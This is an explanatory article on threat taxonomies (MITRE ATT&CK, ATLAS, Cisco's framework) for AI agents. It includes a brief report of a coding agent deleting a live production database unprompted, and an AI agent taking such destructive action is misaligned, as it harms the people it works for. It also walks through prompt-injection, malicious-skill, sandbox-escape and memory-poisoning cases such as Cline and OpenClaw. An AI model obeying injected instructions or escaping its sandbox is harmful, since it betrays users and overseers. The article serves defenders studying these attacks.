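# Threat taxonomies for AI agents: goal hijacking, sabotage and supply-chain compromise

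## How a threat taxonomy is built and used

A threat taxonomy is a categorised list of the things attackers do to computer systems. Security teams use one to give the same attack the same name, whether it appears in an incident at one company or a test at another, and to see which attacks they have prepared for. The best-known example is MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013 to describe break-ins to company networks. Several organisations have since drawn up similar lists for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools, data and often memory.

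### A coding agent and a bug report

A software company might give an agent the job of handling bug reports. A customer files a report on the company's public tracker. The agent reads it, searches the source code for the likely fault, edits a file, runs the tests and submits the change to a human for approval. The language model only produces text, so it does everything else through tools, which are programs it calls by writing out a request. Many developers connect these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Each MCP tool comes with a written description, which the model uses to determine when to call the tool and with what inputs.

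Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model reads in the course of its work. Suppose a model handles a company's bug reports, which anyone can file. One report describes a plausible crash, then tells whoever handles it to paste the server's credentials file into a public comment. The model receives both the company's instructions and the report as text, and it may follow the stranger's instruction as if the company had written it.

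If the agent now drops the bug and looks for passwords, the attack is goal hijacking, which redirects an agent from its assigned task to the attacker's goal. If the agent keeps fixing bugs, but the attacker has planted a false note in its memory that makes its fixes introduce faults, the attack is sabotage, the deliberate corruption of an agent's reasoning, memory, data or results. If the attacker files no report and instead tampers with a package or an MCP tool description that the company gets from a third party, the attack is a supply-chain compromise.

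Something similar happened in February 2026 to Cline, a company that makes a coding agent of the same name. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly used prompt injection against the AI system that sorted incoming issues in Cline's code repository, and combined this with a weakness in the build process to obtain credentials for publishing Cline's software. On 17 February someone used a still-valid token to release an unauthorised version, which also installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, that users had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a security blog, places the injected text in an issue's title and reports about 4,000 downloads over eight hours. That figure counts downloads rather than compromised machines, and Cline described the extra software as non-malicious and reported no evidence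 that user data had leaked. The attack involved prompt injection, credential theft and a supply-chain compromise for downstream users, so an analyst who can assign only one label has to leave part of it out.

A company can find such weaknesses before attackers do by red teaming, which means carrying out authorised attacks on its own system. For the coding agent, the red team might give a test copy bug reports that contain hidden instructions and record what it does.

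### The parts of ATT&CK

ATT&CK grew out of a MITRE research exercise in which one team imitated known intruders inside a heavily monitored part of MITRE's own network while another team tried to spot them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The attacking team needed a list of real behaviours to plan its scenarios, and the defending team needed the same list to measure its progress. MITRE wrote the first version in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

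Most people meet ATT&CK as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's immediate goal at one stage of an attack. The entries in a column are techniques, the methods of reaching that goal, and some of them open out into subtechniques, which are more specific variants. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the levels with stolen passwords:

- The tactic is Credential Access.
- One technique for it is to dump credentials from the operating system.
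- A subtechnique says where they come from, for instance the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins.
- A procedure is one concrete implementation, such as an attacker who uses PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory.

The levels do not form a strict hierarchy. That procedure is also an instance of the separate entries for PowerShell and process injection. A technique can appear in several columns because the same method may serve several goals, although each subtechnique has only one parent.

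Each entry has a page with a stable identifier, a description and links. Some links lead to the groups and malicious software that have used the technique, each with a recorded procedure, which is a sentence on how they used it. Others lead to advice on detection and to mitigations, which are classes of measures, such as network segmentation, that can stop the technique from working. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that MITRE rebuilt the detection material in October 2025. MITRE now provides "detection strategies", which describe a general approach to spotting a technique, and "analytics", which contain the detection logic for a particular platform.

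ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix covers company networks and cloud services, and MITRE keeps separate matrices for mobile phones and industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the Enterprise matrix in version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 subtechniques, along with 44 mitigations, 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics. A few of the new techniques concern AI. Two years earlier, MITRE's *Updates* (2024) listed 14 tactics, 203 techniques and 453 subtechniques.

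MITRE builds the matrix mainly from published reports of real incidents. It also admits published research on new attack methods, since intruders tend to adopt them. Relying on this evidence keeps out techniques that are possible in theory but too awkward for anyone to use. However, Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. The matrix therefore records what intruders were caught doing in incidents that someone then wrote up, and a missing technique is only weak evidence that nobody uses it.

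### An intrusion in four columns

In an ordinary break-in, an intruder might find a web form that passes whatever visitors type straight to a database, and type in database commands, an attack called SQL injection. MITRE treats this as a case of the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. Here the technique serves Initial Access, the tactic of getting into the network.

Once on the server, the intruder runs ipconfig, a standard Windows command that prints the machine's network settings. The tactic is now Discovery, which means learning about the surrounding environment. Administrators run ipconfig all the time, so Strom and colleagues advise that storing a record of its use may be enough and that an alert every time would be excessive. The intruder then dumps passwords from the memory of LSASS, which is Credential Access and much harder to explain as routine maintenance. In the Exfiltration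 step, the intruder uses an administrator's password to open the customer records and copies them out of the network.

Described this way, the break-in has four points where a defender could notice or stop it. The order is specific to this example, because ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed sequence and need not all occur in one intrusion. By contrast, the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has ordered phases.

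The classification of an action also depends on its motive. An intruder may delete files to cover their tracks or to hurt the victim, and the operation on the disk is the same. In the 2020 revision of their account, Strom and colleagues put deletion for concealment under Defense Evasion and deletion for damage under Impact. The log records only that files were deleted, so the analyst has to infer the motive from the intruder's other actions.

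### How the columns change

MITRE has revised its taxonomy several times. The Exfiltration tactic at first covered both gathering data and removing it. MITRE later made Collection a separate tactic because the two happen at different moments and a defender can catch them in different places. It added the Impact tactic in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had exposed a gap in a taxonomy centred on information theft. In 2020 it added subtechniques because some techniques had become very broad while others described a single narrow behaviour.

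The latest large change came in version 19, on 28 April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion in two (*Updates*, 2026). Defense Evasion had for years had the most techniques of any column, with 42 on MITRE's poster *Enterprise Framework* (2023). One successor, Stealth, covers only concealment that leaves the defensive systems intact. The other, Defense Impairment, covers direct interference with those systems. Making a malicious program look like an ordinary Windows service falls under Stealth, and switching off the antivirus software falls under Defense Impairment.

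The entry for switching off security tools used to be subtechnique T1562.001, in MITRE's *Impair Defenses* under the old Defense Evasion tactic. The current entry, MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), has a creation date of 14 April 2026, though one of its procedure examples is the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid. Stealth inherited Defense Evasion's identifier. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide by the vendor D3 Security, explains that old records with that identifier still match a tactic, but one that covers a narrower set of behaviours. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* gives customers of its detection product instructions for finding and relabelling the affected rules. A team that ignored the change would have an inaccurate map of its defences, even though neither the defences nor the attackers had changed.

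### Objective, stage, method and failure

ATT&CK sorts by stage and then by method. A taxonomy can also sort by at least two other principles, the attacker's final objective and the system's failure, and the bug-report attack can be classified by all four. The attacker's final objective might be to ship a tampered release to the company's customers. When the agent opens the credentials file, the stage is Credential Access. The method is indirect prompt injection. The system's failure is that the agent acted on a stranger's text while it had access to a token that could publish software.

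Sorting threats by the attacker's objective helps with setting priorities, since a manager who has never heard of process injection can still judge whether the business would survive a software release containing malicious code. It helps much less with detection, because attackers can reach the same objective in many different ways. Sorting by attack stage helps responders see how far an attack has progressed and what they may still be able to prevent.

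Methods, or techniques, are the level at which somebody can write a test or a detection rule, and Strom and colleagues defend this level at most length. They argue that broad models such as the Kill Chain and STRIDE (Microsoft's scheme of threat types) convey an attacker's goals but not the individual actions, while databases of software exploits describe actions so specific that the reader loses sight of why anyone would take them. Techniques fall between the two and are specific enough for a defender to know what to log.

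A failure mode is a way in which a system goes wrong, whether or not an attacker caused it. Engineers can repair one without knowing who might exploit it, and a list of failure modes can include accidents, unlike a list of attacker behaviour. MITRE considered giving SQL injection its own entry in its list of attacker behaviour but decided against it, because SQL injection exploits a flaw in badly designed software and its variants do not differ much in how intruders carry them out or how defenders stop them. MITRE instead included it under Exploit Public-Facing Application and left the finer description to other catalogues such as CWE, its list of software weaknesses.

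Goal hijacking, sabotage and supply-chain compromise do not all belong to the same level. Supply-chain compromise is most naturally a method, a way in through somebody else's component, but in the Cline case it was also what the attacker achieved. Sabotage is closer to an objective. Goal hijacking is harder to place because it describes what has happened to the agent, and an attacker will usually want it as a means to something else. Anyone who lists the three together has to decide which sense of each term is meant.

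### Names, tests and the coloured matrix

Supporters claim three uses for a shared taxonomy. The simplest is to give incidents common names. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK a "common language" and cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations rated it critical or very important to their security operations strategy. The survey figure is evidence of adoption, but it does not measure whether those organisations stopped more attacks. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025), a systematic review, covers academic work that applies the vocabulary to threat intelligence, incident response, attack modelling and the ranking of vulnerabilities. Many groups use the same techniques, however, and Strom and colleagues advise against attributing an attack on the basis of its techniques alone.

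A taxonomy can also serve as a list of things to test. In adversary emulation, testers copy the documented techniques of a particular group and check whether the defences detect them. In red teaming, as Strom and colleagues more strictly define it, the team starts without such intelligence and tries to reach an end goal undetected, using the ATT&CK matrix as a source of ideas. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS, MITRE's companion to ATT&CK for AI systems, arguing that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". This is the firm's impression from its own practice, and it gives no figures. Working through a taxonomy can also become a checkbox exercise, and Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK is not a checklist of things that all need addressing.

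The remaining use of a taxonomy is to map which defences exist. The usual measure is technique coverage, the share of the taxonomy's entries that have at least one test or detection rule. A company with a rule for 91 of the 227 Enterprise techniques has coverage of 40%. If it also counts subtechniques, it divides by 706, and the percentage may be quite different.

The team displays the result by colouring in the matrix. The colours are stored in a file. In MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), for example, each record holds a technique's identifier, its tactic, a colour code and a comment, and a viewer program colours the squares to match. MITRE's colours in that file mark what changed in the release. A security team would choose its own, perhaps green where a detection rule exists, yellow where the system only stores the relevant logs, and white where there is neither. A manager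 can then see at a glance that, say, Initial Access is mostly green and Exfiltration mostly white, and decide where to spend money. Sales staff can use the same picture to compare two products.

Whoever draws up a coverage map decides what a technique needs before its square is marked green. Strom and colleagues ask whether stored data is enough or an alert is required, how many analytics a technique needs, whether preventive controls count, and whether the defence must have been tested. They regard full coverage as unrealistic. According to *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026), existing detection rules cover only a fraction of ATT&CK's techniques. Even a green square may stand for a rule that catches only one procedure. For example, a rule that watches for ipconfig will miss an intruder who gets the same network settings through PowerShell.

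## MITRE ATLAS and the OpenClaw investigation

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) applies the structure of ATT&CK to attacks on AI systems. It contains tactics, techniques and mitigations, as well as case studies that each break one attack into steps and assign a technique to every step.

### From classifiers to agents

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors drew up the first version of ATLAS in 2020 under the name Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The typical target then was a model that scored or sorted things. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, describes an exercise from that year in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. Without touching the model's code, the team sent it enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy misjudged,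 and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

ATT&CK had no tactic for most of this, so MITRE added two. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, such as querying a public service or obtaining the model's files. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building the copy or poisoning the model (corrupting it through its training data). When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, it took the other 14 tactics directly from ATT&CK.

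MITRE began adding agent techniques to the matrix in earnest in autumn 2025. It worked with the security company Zenity to adapt techniques from Zenity's open-source AI Agents Attack Matrix. MITRE's notes for the September 2025 release list seven new techniques and eight new subtechniques. Several fit the bug-report agent described earlier. Planting a false note in its memory is AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory. Getting it to paste a credentials file into a public comment is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. An attacker might first try to find out which tools the agent has and what triggers it, which is Discover AI Agent Configuration.

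In that release, MITRE also renamed an older technique from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The old name implied that something was wrong with the plugin, but the new one covers an attacker deciding when a tool runs, even if the tool works as its developer intended.

The first update of 2026, which focused on the services around an agent, included AI Service API, a technique that Zenity helped to shape. In it, attackers use an AI provider's ordinary interface as part of their own infrastructure. SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API to communicate with its operators, inspired the technique. NHI Mgmt Group's *MITRE ATLAS and agentic AI security* adds that the update also covered stealing credentials through an agent's tools, destroying data, and clickbait aimed at agents that browse the web. An online guide titled *MITRE ATLAS* lists two additions for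 February, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host. In the second, the attacker uses an agent's tools to break out of its container or sandbox.

Part of this growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with member organisations such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with helping to produce more than 45 new techniques and subtechniques and more than 20 case studies. The team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. MITRE's *ATLAS* repositories on GitHub now include an AI agent that answers questions about the framework.

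### Counts and versions

The number of techniques has more than tripled since the launch of the website, and about half of the increase came after September 2025.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Subtechniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| v5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| v5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

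The 2021 and September 2025 figures are MITRE's own. The November 2025 figures come from a vendor's guide, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. For May 2026, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived extract of MITRE's data file, gives 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders gives the number of case studies and a total of about 170 entries, including subtechniques. The data file for the newest release, 2026.07, is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which still has 16 tactics, as in 2021. MITRE evidently reworked the tactics shared with ATT&CK after importing them, because their current entries have creation dates between January 2022 and October 2025.

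Other pages match counts to the wrong versions. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the November figures for v5.4.0, but MITRE had added more techniques by that release, in February 2026. SnailSploit's *AATMF vs MITRE ATLAS* attributes the September counts to "v4.6.0", which is the website's version number, not the data's. Gray Swan AI's *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026), which maps the company's products to the matrix, refers to "v4.1" with 14 tactics and 66 techniques, but MITRE's notes list 66 techniques with 15 tactics under v5.0.0.

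These slips matter when somebody calculates technique coverage. A vendor with tests for 60 of the 66 techniques in the September 2025 release can advertise 91% coverage, but the same tests cover only 59% of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 release. If a buyer compares two vendors' percentages without checking which release each used, the difference may only reflect when each vendor wrote its marketing material.

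### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

ATT&CK rests mainly on reports of real intrusions. ATLAS relies more heavily on published research, so an attack that worked once in a university laboratory can appear beside one that criminals have used. Since September 2025 MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity levels, which record the evidence behind it:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
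- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Without maturity labels, a crowded column could mean that attackers often use those techniques or that researchers find the subject interesting. A security team with time to examine only ten techniques couldn't tell which. The Secure AI team later added a filter to the ATLAS website that lets users sort the matrix by maturity.

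The levels reflect what somebody has documented about a technique, not how dangerous or difficult it is. In the July 2026 data, MITRE rates searching pre-print repositories for information about a target as Demonstrated, and searching journals and conference proceedings as only Feasible, even though reading a conference paper is no harder than reading a pre-print. By MITRE's definition, a single incident is enough for a technique to be rated Realized, so that label does not show how often the technique works or how much damage it does.

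A subtechnique can also have weaker evidence than its parent. MITRE rates the acquisition of public AI artifacts as Realized but the subtechnique for datasets as Demonstrated, so the subtechnique's rating is the better guide for planning around datasets.

### OpenClaw and the four cases

OpenClaw is the open-source agent that was installed on developers' machines without their consent in the Cline incident. Its tools let it run commands, read and write files, and send email, and it can finish tasks without a human watching each step. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, divides the system into several parts. The runtime executes the agent's work. A gateway handles authentication and passes messages to and from services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Users can extend the agent with skills, which are add-on packages from a marketplace called ClawHub.

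MITRE (2026) published its investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February, about two weeks after the earliest of its four cases. Security researchers carried out all four attacks, so the cases show what was possible, not what criminals were doing. MITRE describes each case briefly and lists the techniques for all four in one table, from which readers can infer which technique each step probably used.

In the first case, from 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher was able to read credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. This corresponds to Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, under the tactic Credential Access. The researcher then typed requests into the chat interface and got the agent to use its skills, which led to root access (full administrative control) inside the agent's container.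 The typed requests correspond to direct prompt injection, and the use of skills corresponds to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

A day later, researchers uploaded a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt to the marketplace. An agent that ran the skill would execute code of the researchers' choosing on the user's computer. MITRE's table lists this entry route under Initial Access as "AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software". OpenClaw gave third-party skills the agent's full privileges, so the skill did not have to exploit a bug in the agent. The researchers also exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which is evidence of how easily a skill could gain trust on the marketplace but is not a count of compromised users.

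In the case of 1 February, the victim only had to click a link. The malicious page used cross-site request forgery, which makes a victim's browser send commands the victim never intended, to reach the OpenClaw gateway on the same machine. Those commands changed the agent's configuration, which allowed an attacker to turn off user confirmation, escape the sandbox and run commands directly on the computer. The matching ATLAS entries are User Execution: Malicious Link, then Modify AI Agent Configuration, then Escape to Host. The attack took milliseconds. Conscia, a security firm, reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 for the vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253, and a fix in OpenClaw version 2026.1.29. The attacker did not need to manipulate the language model, and an engineer would recognise most of the chain as an ordinary web vulnerability.

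The last case, dated 3 February, depended on manipulating the model. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid an indirect prompt injection in a web page. The injection imitated the special markers OpenClaw used to structure the model's input, which led the model to silently call a tool that could execute anything. The resulting script planted instructions in the system prompts of later sessions, so the agent kept taking new commands from a remote server. The steps fit indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and, for the planted instructions, persistence through poisoned context.

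### Chokepoints and their limits

MITRE combined the cases into a graph of attack paths and found that several techniques recurred: direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques". A defence at a step that several attacks share is more useful than one that blocks a single path.

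The investigation also proposed mitigations. These are some of the entries, with MITRE's maturity ratings:

| Tactic | Technique | Maturity | Mitigations include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Realized | Limits on what agent tools may do |
| Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | Demonstrated | Restricting tools when the agent handles untrusted data |
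| Execution | User Execution: Malicious Link | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Demonstrated | Protecting memory, separating the agent's components |
| Privilege Escalation | Escape to Host | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Defense Evasion | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Realized | Human approval of actions |
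| Impact | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated | Human approval of actions |

The three techniques without a mitigation are the main steps of the one-click attack. OpenClaw's developers fixed the particular bug, but MITRE did not yet have general advice on protecting an agent's configuration, which it had identified as a chokepoint. The defence against prompt injection would not have stopped the one-click attack, which bypassed the model, but it might well have stopped HiddenLayer's page from reaching the execution tool.

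Four cases are also weak evidence of what attackers are likely to do. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood and frequency as a guide to priorities, but the frequencies here come from demonstrations that researchers chose to perform. Criminals were already active in the skills marketplace. According to Conscia, researchers discovered 341 malicious skills from a campaign known as ClawHavoc, about 12% of the registry, and later scans found more than 800. Most of the 341 delivered software that steals data from Macs. Trellix, another security firm, describes malicious skills that tricked the user into running a command or installing a fake companion tool. These attacks can work without deceiving the agent, and Trellix mapped them to ATT&CK.

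MITRE's claim to have found seven techniques "unique to OpenClaw" needs some care as well. The same passage describes all the techniques as fairly mature because others had demonstrated or used them elsewhere. Several entries in the table, including AI Agent Context Poisoning and Modify AI Agent Configuration, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. The part specific to OpenClaw was mostly its design. It stored web pages, user commands and the output of skills in one memory, with no record of which was which. A single agent read untrusted material and also had access to the whole file system, the credentials and the network. It could delete files or send data out without anyone's approval. These are failures of the system, in the sense used earlier. They are probably the investigation's most useful findings for defenders, because a company can repair them without first predicting which technique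 an attacker will choose.

Defenders need tests to check the repairs. Secure AI has begun work on threat emulation for AI systems, with guidance and playbooks for imitating known attacks. Its initial scenarios used prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that let a tester swap in different models, and plans to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's software for automating such exercises. Chatbots are a sensible place to start, but attacking them mostly tests whether injected text changes the reply. The OpenClaw cases depended on what the agent did next, when it ran a tool or changed its own settings.

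### Three attacks in a matrix of stages

Supply-chain compromise has the clearest place in ATLAS, as a technique under Initial Access with subtechniques for AI software and for models. Separate entries cover preparatory steps, such as publishing poisoned datasets or a poisoned agent tool. The Initial Access classification fits the OpenClaw skill, where the package was the means of access, better than the Cline incident, where the compromised package was the result of the attack.

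ATLAS splits goal hijacking across several columns. The injected text that redirects the agent falls under Execution. If the attacker stores the instruction in memory so that it works again in later sessions, that step falls under Persistence, and whatever the redirected agent then does may count as Exfiltration or Impact. An analyst therefore cannot find how many incidents involved a hijacked goal by counting the entries in one column. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, so placing prompt injection there stretches the definition, but this is reasonable because text in an agent's input can trigger the same actions as a program.

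ATLAS divides sabotage differently. The effects fall under Impact, which MITRE describes as including business processes that look fine but that the attacker has altered. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation and Erode AI Model Integrity could both apply. The corruption that produces the effect usually happens earlier. False notes in an agent's memory count as Persistence even if the attacker only wants the agent's work to be wrong and doesn't care about keeping access. The analyst has to add the purpose, because the matrix records only when the corruption took place.

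ATLAS and ATT&CK also update their tactics at different times. The July 2026 release of ATLAS still has a Defense Evasion tactic, which links to the ATT&CK identifier that has belonged to Stealth since April. ATLAS puts the OpenClaw attack that switched off user confirmation under Defense Evasion. Under ATT&CK's new division, the attack would fit Defense Impairment better than Stealth, so a team that follows the link automatically would misclassify it.

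### Lateral movement, command and control, and groups of agents

A criticism still circulating in March 2026 was that ATLAS lacked lateral movement (getting from one compromised system to others), command and control (communicating with compromised systems to direct them), and attacks involving several agents. This criticism relied on a count of techniques from an older version of ATLAS.

The criticism about command and control was almost two years out of date. MITRE created the current tactic on 11 April 2024, and the SesameOp case has since provided an AI-specific example. The OpenClaw investigation may have added to the confusion, because MITRE titled the HiddenLayer case "Command & Control via Prompt Injection" but its summary table has no row for that tactic.

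MITRE added the Lateral Movement tactic on 27 October 2025, so the September 2025 release, with its 15 tactics, does not include it. In its description, MITRE mentions movement towards model registries, training pipelines and the databases that models search. It also identifies agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

The complaint about groups of agents has more merit. None of the 16 tactic descriptions deals with messages between agents, and all four OpenClaw cases concern attacks on a single agent. An analyst can still record an attack that spreads between agents, but only by combining entries written for other purposes. Suppose one agent summarises bug reports and passes the summaries to a second agent that edits the code. A malicious instruction in a report ends up in the summary, and the second agent obeys it. The analyst could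 enter this as indirect prompt injection followed by tool invocation, perhaps with Lateral Movement in between. Those labels would not show that the attack spread because the second agent trusted whatever the first one sent.

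## Cisco's 2025 framework: three attacks as attacker objectives

ATLAS spreads goal hijacking and sabotage over several columns. In December 2025 the network equipment maker Cisco published a taxonomy that lists both, along with supply-chain compromise, among its top-level attacker objectives. According to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), which reported the launch on 16 December, the frameworks that security teams already used missed many threats specific to AI tools.

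*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework in full. It covers attacks on AI systems and 25 kinds of harmful content that a system might produce, from hate speech to unauthorised legal advice.

### Four levels and their numbers

The taxonomy has 19 objectives, which Chang and colleagues describe as the attacker's ultimate goals or motives. The next two levels contain 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The lowest level consists of procedures, such as a particular script or the choice of Base64 to disguise an instruction. Cisco doesn't catalogue these because there are too many and they change too quickly.

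An entry's identifier shows its place in the hierarchy. One of Cisco's examples is an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate one, "database_query", and gives it a higher priority. An agent that calls the tool then reaches the attacker's copy. Cisco's labels for this are:

- Objective OB-003, Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation.
- Technique AITech-3.1, which has the same name as the objective.
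- Subtechnique AISubtech-3.1.2, Trusted Agent Spoofing.
- A procedure without a number, which would be the attacker's actual code and settings.

Cisco intends each level for a different audience. According to its launch post, *The New Baseline for AI Security*, executives work with objectives, security leaders with techniques, and engineers and researchers with subtechniques, while red teams build and test the procedures.

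The appendix to Cisco's report lists all 40 techniques but only 111 subtechniques. The missing one is probably Model Inversion, which is labelled as a technique but has a subtechnique's three-part number, AITech-10.2.1. The report also counts all 25 kinds of harmful content as subtechniques of a single technique, which is a bigger problem for anyone calculating technique coverage. A filter that caught only harmful content could therefore cover 22% of subtechniques and 2.5% of techniques without protecting an agent's tools or memory.

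### Objectives beside MITRE's tactics

A MITRE tactic describes what the adversary is trying to do at a given moment, whereas a Cisco objective is the reason for the whole attack. If the bug-report agent opens a credentials file for an attacker, that step counts as Credential Access in ATLAS whatever the attacker does next. In Cisco's taxonomy, the objective depends on why the attacker wanted the credentials. It is Data Privacy Violations (OB-008) if the attacker wanted to read private data, or Supply Chain Compromise (OB-009) if the attacker wanted to publish a tampered release.

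However, some of the 19 objectives are not ends in themselves. MITRE treats two of them, Persistence and Privilege Compromise, as stages of an attack, since few attackers want to stay in a system or gain higher privileges for its own sake. Jailbreak, getting a model to break its safety rules, is a method, and the only technique listed under it has the same name. Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks describes a type of input.

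Cisco also acknowledges in its launch post that the list of objectives includes feasible attacks that nobody has observed outside research. The report's appendix doesn't mark these attacks, so a security team can't use it, as it can use ATLAS's maturity levels, to separate current threats from possible ones.

### Goal hijacking

Chang and colleagues describe goal hijacking (OB-001) as corrupting an AI system's goals rather than its code. They relate it to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty whose members must criminalise illegal access, data interference and system interference, and they regard goal hijacking as an AI-specific example of all three. The objective has four techniques:

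- Direct Prompt Injection manipulates the prompts or instructions that a user gives the model.
- Indirect Prompt Injection works through outside material, which in Cisco's earlier taxonomy could be a database, document or website.
- Goal Manipulation has one subtechnique for models and agents and another for tools, prompts and resources.
- Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation uses images, audio or video.

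These techniques can overlap. An instruction hidden in a picture on a web page is indirect because of where it comes from and multi-modal because of its format.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a security bulletin from Amazon's cloud business about two of its coding tools, documents an example. The blog Embrace The Red had shown that malicious files could inject prompts into both tools. The attack required the user to have a chat session open and intentionally access the malicious file through a command such as find or grep, which the tool could run without asking for confirmation. In some cases, invisible control characters could hide what was happening. In Cisco's terms, this is indirect injection, and the invisible characters correspond to its obfuscation subtechnique. This researcher's demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but it is not evidence that criminals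 used it.

### Sabotage

Cisco's report never defines Sabotage / Integrity Degradation (OB-007) in prose, so readers have to infer its meaning from the title and the four techniques. In security, integrity means that data and processes are correct and that nobody has altered them without permission.

The first technique, Reasoning Corruption, has no subtechniques. An attacker might corrupt the bug-report agent's reasoning by planting a false explanation of a crash, so that the agent "repairs" working code. Memory System Corruption covers what the agent has stored. One of its subtechniques, Memory Index Manipulation, presumably means tampering with the index the agent uses to find its notes. Data Source Abuse and Manipulation covers corrupted data from third parties, such as a false entry in a list of known software flaws.

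Token Manipulation, the remaining technique, is a poor fit. Its only subtechnique is Token Theft, and stealing an access token does not change the agent's data or reasoning. The thief could use the token for sabotage, but could equally use it to read private files or publish a tampered package. The taxonomy also lists Credential Theft under Privilege Compromise.

Cisco's taxonomy handles poisoned memory better than ATLAS in one respect, because it lets an analyst separate an attacker who wants to keep access from one who wants to cause errors. ATLAS has only Persistence for a false note, while Cisco lists memory injection under Persistence and memory corruption under Sabotage. Choosing between Cisco's two entries requires evidence of the attacker's motive, which a stored note may not provide.

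Likewise, damage counts as sabotage only if an attacker intended it. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes a coding agent that deleted a live production database in July 2025 with no attacker involved. In the same month, someone deliberately tried to make Amazon's coding agent delete data.

### Supply-chain compromise

Chang and colleagues describe supply-chain risk (OB-009) as arising when someone tampers with files, dependencies or build pipelines, turning a harmless model into a means of running code, stealing data or producing harmful output. A dependency is outside software that a program needs to work.

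Dependency / Plugin Compromise is the technique closest to the ordinary meaning of a supply-chain attack. The attacker can publish a malicious package or tool, register a name that users will confuse with a trusted one, or replace a component that people already use (a "rug pull"). Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* compares marketplaces for skills and MCP servers with npm and PyPI, the public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. It argues that the new marketplaces face the same attacks but lack the older registries' decade of work on detecting abuse. A skill can include scripts and compiled programs that run with the agent's full permissions, yet security teams don't scan it like software because it doesn't look like a codebase. The malicious OpenClaw skill described earlier would be a case of Malicious Package / Tool Injection.

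Model or Agentic System Manipulation mostly covers what a tampered component does after it arrives, such as running code or opening network connections. *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) gives the example of model files in formats such as pickle, which can execute an attacker's code when a program loads them. The third technique, Detection Evasion, includes disguised code and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular inputs.

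The boundaries are loose here too. SQL injection is a subtechnique of system manipulation, but an attacker can use it on a company's own web form without involving a supplier.

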